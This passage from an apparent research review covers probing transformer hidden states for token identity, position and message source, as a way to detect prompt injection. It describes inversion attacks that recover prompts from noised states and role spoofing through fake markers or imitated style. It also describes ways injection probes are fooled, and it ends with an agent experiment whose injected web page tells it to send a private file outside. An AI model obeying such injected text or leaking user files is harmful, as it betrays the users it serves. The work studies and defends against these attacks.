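One design initially looked promising. It concentrated the noise in 128 directions that had little effect on Mistral 7B's predictions for the amount of confusion they caused. The attacker's success fell to 7%, compared with 93–95% for other kinds of noise that disturbed the predictions equally. But this attacker chose the candidate at the smallest ordinary distance. A better attacker takes the noise into account and chooses the candidate state $h_c$ that minimises

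$$d^2 = (\tilde{h} - h_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\tilde{h} - h_c)$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the noisy state and $\Sigma$ describes how much noise there is in each direction. The formula gives less weight to directions with more noise.

For example, suppose the true state is (0, 0), another candidate is (5, 1), and the typical noise is 10 in the first number and 0.1 in the second. If the attacker observes (4, 0.05), the wrong candidate is closer by ordinary distance, at 1.4 compared with 4. After dividing each difference by the typical noise, the true state is 0.6 away and the wrong one is 9.5 away. An attacker who measured distance this way picked the right prompt every time against Bell's promising design.

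One defence added noise to all the numbers in the state, with more where it affected predictions less. This kept the attacker's success at or below 0.1% in all 32 combinations of model and layer, but only at the most private end of the trade-off between privacy and prediction. Bell therefore suggests changing the model itself. A new architecture that separates the information needed for prediction from the rest gave a better trade-off, but it predicted text less accurately after the same amount of training.

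Thomas and colleagues propose Cascade, a scheme that divides the positions of a prompt among several companies so that no single company has the complete sequence of states that a token-by-token search requires. They report that Cascade resists both their own attack and earlier ones.

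## What does a deep state still show about its own token and position?

Reconstructing a prompt token by token takes many runs of the model. A quicker test, called a probe, applies a simple calculation to one hidden state from deep in the network, usually multiplying it by a matrix (a linear probe). If the result shows which token was at that position, or how far into the text it was, the information can be read directly from the state, not just recovered by reconstruction. Attention heads also start by multiplying states by matrices, so later layers can easily access information that a linear probe can read.

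### Matching a state to its token

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, ran this test on BERT, an early 12-layer transformer without a causal mask, whose states can draw on text in both directions. They call a token identifiable if some function of its hidden state picks out the right input. For each layer $\ell$ they trained a function $\hat{g}_\ell$ to turn the state $e_i^\ell$ at position $i$ back into the vector $x_i$ that entered the network there. The reader then chooses the nearest input vector from the same passage:

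$$\hat{c}_\ell(e_i^\ell) = \text{NN}\big(\hat{g}_\ell(e_i^\ell)\big)$$

where NN stands for nearest neighbour. The passages had 58 tokens on average, and the reader never saw the test passages in training.

Without any training, comparing a state directly with the input vectors worked well up to layer 4, and then success fell steadily. With a trained matrix, the reader identified 93% of tokens even at the last layer, as long as it compared vectors by angle rather than distance. A small neural network did about as well. The deeper layers had therefore changed how the states encode the token but left most of the information easy to extract. When Brunner and colleagues applied a reader trained on layer 1 to the last two layers, it identified fewer than 70% of tokens, which also suggests that the encoding changes with depth.

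The reader scored 93% when choosing among the few dozen tokens in one passage, which is easier than choosing from BERT's whole vocabulary of about 30,000. Each input vector also included a position vector, so a state that had kept only its position could still have been matched to the right input. Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT loses much of its position information after layer 3, which makes this explanation less likely, but a test using the token's vector alone would have ruled it out.

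They also trained readers to recover tokens one, two or three places away. This worked much less often than for the state's own token, and success fell with distance and depth. A simple reader of one BERT state can therefore usually identify the token at that position but not the tokens around it.

### How much of a state comes from its own token?

The same paper measures mixing by asking how sensitive a state is to each input. The contribution of input $i$ to the state at position $j$ is the size of the gradient, as a share of the total:

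$$c_{i,j}^{\ell} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^{\ell} / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^{\ell} / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

The median contribution of a state's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. If all tokens in a 58-token passage contributed equally, each would contribute 1.7%, so even after the last layer a state's own token contributed about six times the average. Nearby words contributed most of the rest. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the state's own for 30% of states, but the reader still identified 93% of tokens.

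These results are compatible because a small contribution can still be easy to read. If we change the toy language so that a state equals the current token plus ten times the previous one, the current token gets only about 9% of the total weight. But we can still read it from the last digit, since "5 then 2" gives 52. A real network can similarly keep token identity readable by storing it in a different direction from context.

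Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, object that a gradient ignores the size of the input vector itself. They measure mixing inside one layer by splitting the output of its attention step into two vectors. One contains everything that came from other positions, and the other contains everything that came from the same position, including what the residual connection carries forward. The split is exact, because LayerNorm's rescaling can be applied to each part separately. The mixing ratio is

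$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{context}_i \rVert}{\lVert \text{context}_i \rVert + \lVert \text{own}_i \rVert}$$

If a position's own part has length 10 and the part from other positions has length 2.3, the ratio is 19%, even if the head gave 97% of its attention to other positions. The averages on Wikipedia text show how much the answer depends on what the researcher counts:

| What the measure includes | BERT | RoBERTa |
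|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the vectors that attention adds | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with the residual assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths, with the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths, with the residual and LayerNorm | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Attention mixed less than its weights suggested because its output was small compared with the residual. The value and output matrices tend to shrink their input, and heads often give their largest weights to tokens with small value vectors, as with attention sinks. LayerNorm's learned scale slightly reduced the share from other positions further. Mixing was also weaker in larger models, at 37% in the smallest BERT and 15% in the largest.

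If each of 12 layers replaced 18.8% of its input and kept the rest, about 8% of the original would remain, close to the 10.7% that Brunner and colleagues measured for the whole network. The comparison is rough because vector lengths do not simply multiply across layers and Kobayashi and colleagues left out the MLPs. Their 18.8% ratio also treats a position's incoming state as its own, although from the second layer on that state already contains context.

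### Token identity in newer decoder models

BERT is trained to fill in hidden words and also to reproduce some visible ones, so Kobayashi and colleagues expect it to copy most of its input through its layers. A decoder-only model is trained to predict the next token instead, which it could do well without keeping a clear record of the current one.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on every layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models that turn text into vectors for search. Their test was harder than the one for BERT, because the probe had to pick the token from the entire vocabulary. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, lowest across roughly the middle half of the network, and then partly recovered before falling again near the end.

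The recovery is evidence that the middle layers had not erased the token. In a causal model, the earlier tokens $x_{<t}$ fix all the earlier states. Once we know those tokens, the state $h_t$ at position $t$ depends only on the state below it, so the data processing inequality gives

$$I\big(x_t;\, h_t^{(\ell+1)} \mid x_{<t}\big) \le I\big(x_t;\, h_t^{(\ell)} \mid x_{<t}\big)$$

Later layers cannot recover information about the current token that the middle layers lost, because no earlier position ever had it. They can only make the remaining information easier to read. The probe's accuracy could also rise even if no information about the token survived, because the earlier text often allows a good guess at the current token, and attention can copy that guess from an earlier position.

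A second result from Rizwan and colleagues supports the view that information about wording survives. They compared each sentence's states with those of a paraphrase and those of a sentence that used nearly the same words but meant something else. In the middle layers, where token identity was hardest to recover with probes, the states were most likely to be closer to those of the similarly worded sentence. Wording therefore still strongly affected the states. Tests of meaning also tended to give poor results in these layers, so the models had not simply replaced information about wording with information about meaning.

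In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models for a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, the accuracy of linear probes started at 80–100% and fell with depth, but it fell less in large decoders than in BERT-style models. Accuracy fell most in Turkish, from 95% to 25%, and rare words caused most of the errors. In English, probes for grammatical endings stayed near 90–100% accuracy at every layer.

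Li and Subramani ran the random-label control described earlier and found that probes learned the random labels about as well as the base forms, which is further evidence that the probes were distinguishing individual words. They also compared the residual stream with attention head outputs. In the middle layers, probe accuracy was about 60–90% for the residual stream and 20–40% for the attention outputs, which fits the idea that the residual connection preserves the token.

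The original token vector does not stay intact, however. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 Medium this vector has a length of about 3.1, while the rest of the state grows from 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23. The two parts point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.35. If that figure holds at layer 23, the added material contributes about −3.4 along the token's original direction, enough to cancel the original 3.1. This doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that context overwrites token identity, because an earlier layer may already have copied the token to another direction. BERT's states remained readable after they had moved away from their input vectors.

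*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) provides the closest equivalent to a mixing ratio for Llama 3.1 70B. It compares the size of each layer's additions with the size of the state they are added to. The additions became relatively smaller with depth, especially those from attention, and grew again only in the last few layers. In most of the first half of the network, they tended to cancel part of the existing state. The measure suggests that most of the rewriting happens early, but it can't be compared with BERT's 18.8% mixing ratio because it doesn't separate a token's own contribution from that of other tokens.

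### Words made of several tokens

The readability of token identity drops most suddenly at the end of a multi-token word or name. Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on each layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each probe used one state to predict the current token, one of the three before it, or the next one.

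Feucht and colleagues tested probes that predict the current and preceding tokens from a hidden state, using thousands of factual prompts about subjects such as *Star Wars*. At the last token of a multi-token subject, accuracy for both the current and preceding tokens collapsed within the early layers. At other tokens it declined much more gradually. The same collapse occurred at the last tokens of ordinary multi-token words in Wikipedia articles. It did not occur for single-token subjects, where the probes could still identify the previous token nearly 100% of the time. The researchers call this effect erasure and suggest that the model replaces the individual tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

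The collapse means that a linear probe can no longer read the tokens reliably, but the state may still contain the information needed to recover them. If a state represents "northeastern" as a unit, anyone with the model's tokenizer can look up its four tokens. A linear probe cannot do this look-up, because it has a single direction for the token "he" and would need that direction to appear in the state of every word that contains "he". The inversion attacks described earlier also recovered nearly every token, including those of long words, from much deeper layers of a similar Llama model.

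A nonlinear probe, or a linear one trained only on the ends of long words, would show how hidden the pieces are, but Feucht and colleagues used neither. They did check whether their probes had seen too few names in training, and found that this did not explain the result in Llama 2.

They also used the drop in accuracy to search for sequences that the models treat as units. In Llama 2, 44.9% of the sequences they found in Wikipedia text were multi-token words or names, but in Llama 3 only 5% were. Some of the others were plausible units, such as "gold medalists", but many were arbitrary fragments. A sudden drop is therefore weak evidence that a model has combined tokens into a word.

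### How position gets into a state

Every design adds token identity to the residual stream at the first layer, but only some also add position there. GPT-2 and BERT do so by learning a vector for each position and adding it to the token's vector.

Rotary encoding, which most current open models use, works inside attention. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If the angle is 10 degrees per position, a query at position 5 turns by 50 degrees and a key at position 3 by 30. At positions 105 and 103 the angles are 1,050 and 1,030 degrees. The difference is 20 degrees both times, so the score is the same. In general, for a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$,

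$$\langle R(m)\,q,\; R(n)\,k \rangle = q^\top R(n-m)\,k$$

where $R$ is the rotation. The score depends on the distance between the two positions and not on where they are in the text. The value vectors are not rotated, so rotary encoding adds nothing directly to the residual stream.

A model can still work out absolute position from the causal mask, because a token at position $t$ can attend to exactly $t$ tokens. If a head gives them all the same score $s$, softmax gives each one the weight

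$$\alpha_{tj} = \frac{e^{s}}{t\,e^{s}} = \frac{1}{t}$$

Now let the first token have a value of 1 in some direction and all other tokens a value of 0. The head's output in that direction is

$$z_t = \frac{1}{t}\cdot 1 + \frac{t-1}{t}\cdot 0 = \frac{1}{t}$$

An output of 0.25 means the token is fourth in the text. Without a causal mask, every token would attend to the whole text of length $T$ and get the same output, $1/T$, which reveals the text's length but not the token's position.

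This mechanism needs a first token that differs from the rest, such as the special start token in many models. It gets less precise as the text grows. The outputs at positions 2 and 3 differ by 0.17, but those at positions 100 and 101 differ by only 0.0001. After about 180 tokens, neighbouring outputs are closer together than neighbouring bf16 numbers, so some positions would round to the same value. A model with many heads may distinguish positions more precisely than this single head.

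### Reading position from trained models

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and no position encoding. The largest did almost as well as a model with learned position vectors, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.10 compared with 13.05.

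They then trained a small neural network, or probe, on each layer to predict a token's position from 0 to 1,023. At the first layer the probe did no better than chance. Within four layers it could recover position, and by the middle of the network it was about as accurate as on the model with learned position vectors. Accuracy fell in the final layers of every model they tested. It was higher near the start of a text than further in, as the $1/t$ calculation predicts. A BERT-style model, which has no causal mask, had a perplexity of 147 without position encoding, instead of about 4, which suggests that the causal mask is the source of the position information.

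To test whether the model uses this information, Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a chosen one, and the prediction loss rose from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model depends on word order, but not that it uses absolute position, because shuffling also breaks up the phrases in the text.

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, found that the signal doesn't require training or a special first token. They gave an untrained model random vectors as input, and a small neural network could still estimate positions from its states. In an untrained model all attention scores are nearly equal, so the output at position $m$ is an average of $m$ random vectors. Averages of more numbers vary less, and with weights of standard deviation $\sigma$ and states of $d$ numbers,

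$$\text{Var}(o_m) = \frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m}$$

Later positions therefore have shorter attention outputs. LayerNorm evens out the total length of a state, but the relative sizes of the token's own vector and the attention output still depend on position. Chi and colleagues found that in a trained model, the lowest layer followed this pattern closely and higher layers departed from it.

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes instead that position is encoded in the similarity between states. If $m < n$, the average of the first $m$ random vectors and the average of the first $n$ have a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{m/n}$. That gives 0.95 for positions 10 and 11 but 0.5 for positions 10 and 40, so nearby positions have more similar states. In the paper's tests on untrained models, probes predicted position poorly from single states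 but reasonably well from similarities between states. This conflicts with Chi and colleagues' findings in untrained models. For trained models, Haviv and colleagues used probes to show that a single state can reveal position.

The newest evidence on current models with rotary encoding comes from attention scores rather than probe accuracy. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured how much better they could predict an attention score from two tokens' absolute positions than from the distance between them alone. In Llama 3.2 3B, absolute position explained an extra 30% of the variation for the first five tokens, 1.6% for tokens 25 to 49 and 0.3% after token 200. Mistral and Qwen models showed the same decline.

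Removing the causal mask left between 9% and 35% of the average effect, depending on the model. The researchers attribute the remainder to position information in the residual stream, and in Llama they traced 40% of this remainder at the earliest positions to the start token's vector. The mask's contribution is hard to separate from that of the residual stream, because the scores were measured before softmax, where the mask can affect them only through states computed by earlier layers. The models were also never trained without a mask.

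Ruscio and colleagues then removed the single direction that best predicted position from the states of a smaller Llama model. The effect fell by only 3%, so no one direction contains most of the position information. A linear probe can find a direction that predicts position well even though the model relies on many others. System prompts usually come first, so a probe for tagged source could identify them by position alone, using the strong signal at the start of a text.

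## Can a probe read which source a piece of text came from?

In ordinary conversations, linear probes identify the role tag around a piece of text quite reliably, but they may be responding to the text's style or position rather than to the tag itself. Sources also differ in format and set phrases. Tool output is often JSON, a format for structured data, and a model's written-out reasoning has its own phrases, such as "The user wants".

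Such shortcuts can be strong in probes for prompt injection. Researchers often score these probes by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that position in the conversation and text length alone reach 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test, without any access to the model. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a probe that scored 0.998 at detecting injections visible on the screen of a computer-using agent. A control with scrambled text scored the same, so the probe did not need the meaning of the text.

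A fair test therefore compares a probe with a classifier given only the obvious cues. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, using conflicts between system and user instructions, such as "respond in JSON" and "respond in plain prose". Their best probe predicted which instruction Llama 3.1 8B would follow with 97% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of each instruction and which side gave it reached 80%, so the hidden states added 17 points.

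The language model can take the same shortcuts during its own training. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to distinguish system text from user text. The models often relied on the type of task and on how close the text was to the start of the input.

### The same text in five tags

Ye and colleagues tried to isolate the tag's effect by keeping the text constant. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each up to 1,024 tokens long, and placed every passage in each of five role tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained probes on the passages' hidden states, leaving out the tag tokens. Since the words were the same in all five versions, a probe could beat guessing only by detecting how the tag changed the states of the text after it.

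Ye and colleagues controlled for position separately. In many models, the reasoning comes before the final answer within the assistant's turn, so the answer starts later in the sequence. To even out the starting positions, they put random filler text before the other roles.

At each layer, the probe turns a token's hidden state $h$ into a probability for each role $r$:

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'}}}$$

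Training sets the weights $w_r$ and the constant $b_r$. A token's reasoning score is its probability for the reasoning role, which Ye and colleagues call "CoTness", after "chain of thought". Scores for the other four roles are defined the same way, and a token's five scores add up to 100%.

They applied the probes from the middle of the network to a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They ran it with the correct tags, then with no tags, and then with the whole conversation inside user tags. The average scores were:

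| Text and score | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-style text, reasoning score | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User-style text, user score | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant-style text, assistant score | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The reasoning-style text in user tags had a user score of 2%. The score would have been near 100% if it depended only on the tags. The probe had never seen conversational text in training, so the style must change the hidden states much as a real reasoning tag does.

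The scores for untagged text are harder to interpret. The probe has no option for "no tag" and must divide 100% among the roles it was trained on, so a score of 83% doesn't necessarily mean that the style affected the states as strongly as a real tag would. The probe still sorted the untagged text correctly by style, which it would not do if its scores were arbitrary.

Ye and colleagues repeated the test with 200 real conversations and four models. They placed user messages inside tool tags, as if the model had fetched them from a web page:

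| Model | User score, in user tags | User score, in tool tags | Tool score, in user tags | Tool score, in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3 | 88.1% | 78.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 4.1% | 19.5% |

The user score stayed at 76–88% inside tool tags, and the tool score never reached 20%. The tag had even less effect on assistant-style text, which had an assistant score of 85–98% inside tool tags.

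A different experiment kept the tag fixed and changed the style. Ye and colleagues inserted fake reasoning into user messages, and it had a higher average reasoning score (79%) than the model's real reasoning (68%). They then had another model reword the fake reasoning to make the same argument in more ordinary language. The reasoning score fell to 29%, and the user score rose from 3% to 63%. Both versions were inside user tags, so the wording must have caused the change.

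Simply naming a source also affects the scores. Ye and colleagues presented one command in 212 ways. The 24% that introduced it as a user's message accounted for all of the top 5% by user score.

Newer models provide some similar evidence. Gupta and Tembey trained role probes on Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 and used the probes' system score to distinguish prompts with injections from harmless ones. The AUROC was 0.71 for Qwen and 0.77 for Gemma. Both kinds of prompt had the untrusted text in the user's turn, so the role tag cannot explain the difference in their scores.

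The results for the reasoning role may not apply to every model. In a longer account of their work, Ye and colleagues note that probes separated user from assistant text well in every model tested, but separated the reasoning role less clearly in most models than in gpt-oss-20b. Their selection of probes is also a concern, because they accepted a probe only if it identified roles correctly in real conversations, where the style of the text matches its tag. A probe that responds to style can pass that check as easily as one that responds to the tag.

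### System text and position

Position was the strongest cue for system text. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens from the start. Untagged text at the very beginning had a system score close to 100%, and the score fell steadily from there. The real system prompt scored only 5%, about the same as the untagged text just before it.

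The probe's training data had no link between position and role, so the link must come from the language model. This fits the shortcut that Wang and colleagues found in fine-tuned models. It also means the system score drops over the course of a long system prompt, even when the prompt comes first.

Ye and colleagues ran this test only on gpt-oss-20b, and position may matter differently in other models. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases, but gpt-oss followed the policy in most cases where it acted.

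### Instruction or data?

A text's source role is its status as instructions or data, and a role tag does not always determine it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe can read the source role itself in *Readable Before Actionable*.

They put the same command after different requests. After "Execute this request", the words "Calculate 24 plus 76" are an instruction. After "Summarize this note", they are data. The command appeared with quotation marks in half of the prompts and without them in the other half, so that punctuation would not reveal the role. With 60 commands, six families of phrasing, two roles and two formats, this gave

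$$60 \times 6 \times 2 \times 2 = 1{,}440$$

prompts for each model. The probe read the hidden state of the last token before the model acted.

Yu and colleagues tested the probes on commands and phrasings that were absent from training. In the strictest test, they also reversed the link between quotation marks and role. For example, if quoted commands were usually data in training, they were usually instructions in the test. A probe that relied on quotation marks would then fail. The AUROC scores were:

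| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Structural features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New commands | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.534 |
| New phrasings | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.521 |
| Reversed link with quotation marks | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.508 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.501 | 0.498 | 0.499 |

The last column gives the scores of a classifier that saw seven features of the prompt, including its length, punctuation and format, but no hidden states. Its scores near 0.5 are evidence that the probes did not rely on these features.

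The 0.508 in the strictest test is odd, though. The classifier could see the format, so if quotation marks had strongly predicted the role in training, reversing that link in the test should have pushed its score well below 0.5. The link may have been weak, which would make this test less strict than it sounds.

The baseline also was not given the words of the request, and a classifier that recognised "execute" and "summarise" might have done well without any hidden states. The test with new phrasings makes it unlikely that the probe memorised particular words, but it may have detected which task the model was about to do. That would still be useful information about source role, since the request determines both the task and the role.

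The signal was much easier to read at some positions than at others. In a set of attacks on Qwen, the AUROC was 0.972 at the last token before the action, 0.842 for the average state of the injected command and 0.504 at a random token. Llama gave similar results. The causal mask may be one reason the last token is best, since a document's hidden states cannot reflect a request that comes after it.

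Yu and colleagues also checked whether the probe was only recognising the channel, meaning the outside source that supplied the text, such as a tool or stored memory. They used 120 examples that combined three channels with both roles. The channel itself was easy to read, with an accuracy of 98.5%. They then removed the part of each state that identified the channel:

$$h' = h - P_c h$$

where $P_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies in the directions the researchers had found for channel. The AUROC for source role fell only from 0.972 to 0.958. The direction for source role was at an angle of 81.2° to the channel directions. Since $\cos^2(81.2^\circ)$ is about 0.023, only about 2% of its squared length overlapped with them. Qwen therefore represents the channel and the source role largely separately, at least in these examples.

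### Why the two findings are compatible

Ye and colleagues' probes mostly failed to identify the tag when the style contradicted it, while Yu and colleagues' probes identified source role well. These results are compatible because tag and source role are different properties. If a user pastes an email into the chat and asks for a summary, a command in the email has a user tag but is only data. If the user instead says "open the latest email and do what it asks", the command has a tool tag but is an instruction, because the user has authorised it.

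Yu and colleagues used only user messages as example prompts, so the tag stayed the same and the surrounding request determined the answer. Ye and colleagues changed the tag and used no surrounding request.

The competing cues also differed in strength. Yu and colleagues tested quotation marks against a request that plainly stated what to do, while Ye and colleagues tested a whole passage's style against its tag. In most of Yu and colleagues' tests, the training data also included both roles with and without quotation marks, so the probe could learn to ignore the marks. Ye and colleagues trained their probe on web text that did not sound like any particular role, so it could not learn to ignore style.

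### Does the tag disappear from the hidden states?

Experiments by Ye and colleagues support the claim that tags and style move hidden states in overlapping directions, and that style moves them further. Their stated conclusion is broader, that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space" (the space of hidden states). In a footnote, they make much the same claim as the narrower one, describing tags and style as one feature "up to overlapping linear projections".

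To see why the difference matters, suppose a hidden state has two numbers. A user tag adds (1, 1), a tool tag adds (−1, −1), and text that sounds like a user adds (4, 0). Neutral text adds nothing. A probe trained on neutral text will learn to add the two numbers, since the sum is 2 for the user tag and −2 for the tool tag.

| Text | Tag | State | Sum | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | User | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
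| Neutral | Tool | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| User-style | User | (5, 1) | 6 | 1 |
| User-style | Tool | (3, −1) | 2 | −1 |

The probe gives user-style text in a tool tag the same score as neutral text in a user tag, so it gets the tag wrong. But the second number still identifies the tag every time. If the training data had included both styles in both tags, a probe could have learned to use only the second number.

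More generally, let the user tag add $u$, the tool tag subtract $u$, and the user style add $v$. A probe trained on neutral text reads the state along $u$. It mistakes user-style text in a tool tag for user text whenever

$$u \cdot v > \lVert u \rVert^2$$

A probe that reads along

$$w = u - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

ignores the style, because $w \cdot v = 0$. It can still identify the tag unless $u$ and $v$ lie on the same line. In the example, $u$ is (1, 1) and $v$ is (4, 0), so $w$ is (0, 1), which picks out the second number. Real text has many styles, so a linear probe would need part of the tag's effect to lie outside all the directions that style uses.

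The injectivity theorem implies that the tag almost surely remains recoverable in exact arithmetic. The open question is whether a probe can read it. The results of Ye and colleagues show some sign that it can, even with their original probes. In all four models, moving user-style text from user tags to tool tags lowered the user score and raised the tool score, though not by enough to change the probe's answer.

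*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) describes a cleaner way to isolate the tag. It compares two versions of a prompt with exactly the same text. The software encodes the role markers as special tokens in one version and as ordinary tokens in the other. If a model responds differently to the two versions, its hidden states must reflect the difference somewhere.

One probe's failure is also weak evidence that others will fail, because several directions can separate the same two groups. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used three standard methods, each to find a direction that predicted which instruction a model would follow. The three directions reached peak accuracies of 81%, 92% and 97%, but their average cosine similarities were only 0.02 to 0.30.

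### Varying tag and style separately

A direct test would train a probe on every combination of tag and style. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, but they vary tag and style in separate experiments and mostly question the model instead of training a probe. They show the model a conversation, quote a few words and ask whether the message containing them was a tool result.

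One experiment combined several real messages into one, so that text in the middle sounded like a different role from the one on its tag. Another filled the messages with random web text, which gives no clue to the role, and added fake role markers made of ordinary tokens. Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly every time on normal conversations and wrongly every time in both experiments. Other models were more vulnerable to one trick than the other. Fake markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by misleading content than by fake markers.

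Edelman and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen, one on misleading content and one on fake markers. They tested both on kinds of injection that the training had left out. The share of correct answers was:

| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on fake markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
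| Fake markers in Qwen's format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other fake markers | 0% | 36% | 100% |

After training on misleading content, the model identified the true source even when the style suggested a different one. So style doesn't have to hide the tag. But fine-tuning changes how a model computes hidden states, so this doesn't prove that the tag was readable in the original model.

Edelman and colleagues also construct a transformer that tracks the true tag with only two layers and one attention head in each. The first head records, at each role word such as "user" or "tool", whether a real start marker came just before it. The second head finds the latest role word that came right after a real marker. With other weights, the same network accepts fake markers too, or determines the role from the content.

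On conversations without fake markers, the network gives exactly the same answers whether or not it would accept one, so ordinary training data cannot teach it to reject them. When the content also matches the tag, as it usually does, judging the source by content works well too.

In the same study, Edelman and colleagues trained new role probes for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. They used artificial conversations whose messages consisted of random tokens, so that the text had no style. The probes predicted whether each token was in a tool message. Ye and colleagues had trained their probes on single messages, whereas these were trained on whole conversations in which the role kept changing.

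For both models, the new probes caught more than 99% of the tool outputs containing injections that had fooled the model, with no false alarms on normal tool output. Probes based on the earlier method did worse, even though Edelman and colleagues picked the best of more than 100 versions for each model.

However, the probes caught these injections by getting the tag wrong. The injected text was inside a tool message, but the probes labelled part of it as something else. Edelman and colleagues interpret the probe's label as the role the model assigns to the text. The software has a record of the true tag, so a mismatch between the two can reveal an attack. The result also supports the finding that imitation and real tags affect hidden states in similar ways, this time with different training data and newer models. But it doesn't show whether another probe could have read the true tag from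 the same states.

Researchers could place user-style, assistant-style, reasoning-style and tool-style text in every role tag, train a probe to predict the tag, and test it on a style left out of training. They could add fake markers in the same way. If the probe succeeded, the tag would be readable even when the text's style or fake markers conflict with it. If a linear probe failed, a nonlinear one might still succeed. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Edelman and colleagues trained a probe on such combinations.

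Results from injection probes suggest that it is worth training a probe to identify a text's source. Kale and Vishwanath found that standard probes wrongly flagged 92–98% of harmless texts formatted like injections. They then added such texts, and conversations with the injection removed, to the training data as harmless examples. This change alone reduced false alarms on the injection-like texts to 3–16% in applications the probes had seen in training, so the hidden states already contained a better signal than the original probes used.

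## Does the model act on the source signal that a probe can read?

When a system instruction and a user instruction conflict, many language models follow the user, although the system instruction should have priority. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on six 2024-generation models in *Control Illusion*. In one type of conflict, the system message specified at least ten sentences and the user asked for fewer than five. Given only one such instruction, the models followed it 75–91% of the time. When two conflicted, they followed the system instruction only 10–46% of the time on average, depending on the model. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message often raised this rate, but the highest was still only 64%, for GPT-4o.

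Some of these failures had little to do with the source. For example, all six models tended to write in lowercase rather than capitals, whether the system or the user asked for it. Wording that suggested authority also mattered more than role tags. Geng and colleagues put both instructions in the user's message and attributed one to a majority of experts and the other to a minority. When Qwen 7B followed exactly one of them, it followed the majority's 66% of the time. In the original test, it followed the system's instruction 14% of the time.

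Newer models can do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, with overall scores from 33% to 98%. On average, the models followed system instructions in 85% of conflicts with the user, but followed the user's instructions in only 70% of conflicts with text from a tool. Several models refused unauthorised actions more reliably than they ignored injected text meant to change the language or facts of their answer. This may be because they have learned to recognise dangerous requests rather than to track where requests come from.

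A model may be using the source signal even if it gives priority to the wrong source. Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared prompts that split two conflicting instructions between the system and the user with prompts that put both in the user's message. Moving an instruction into the system message made Gemma 4 31B follow it 45 percentage points more often, but made two Llama models follow it 26 and 29 points less often. The Llama models evidently respond to some difference between the two formats, but in the wrong direction. Splitting the instructions also creates a boundary between two messages, so the models may be responding to that rather than to the tag.

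Behaviour alone can't show whether a model misidentifies the source of its input or identifies it correctly but gives it too little weight. Ye and colleagues argue that prompt injection works because models misidentify the source.

### Role scores predict attack success

Ye and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b as an agent with tools such as a command line and asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. They presented this command in the 212 ways mentioned earlier, using templates that named the user, a tool, the assistant or nobody as its source.

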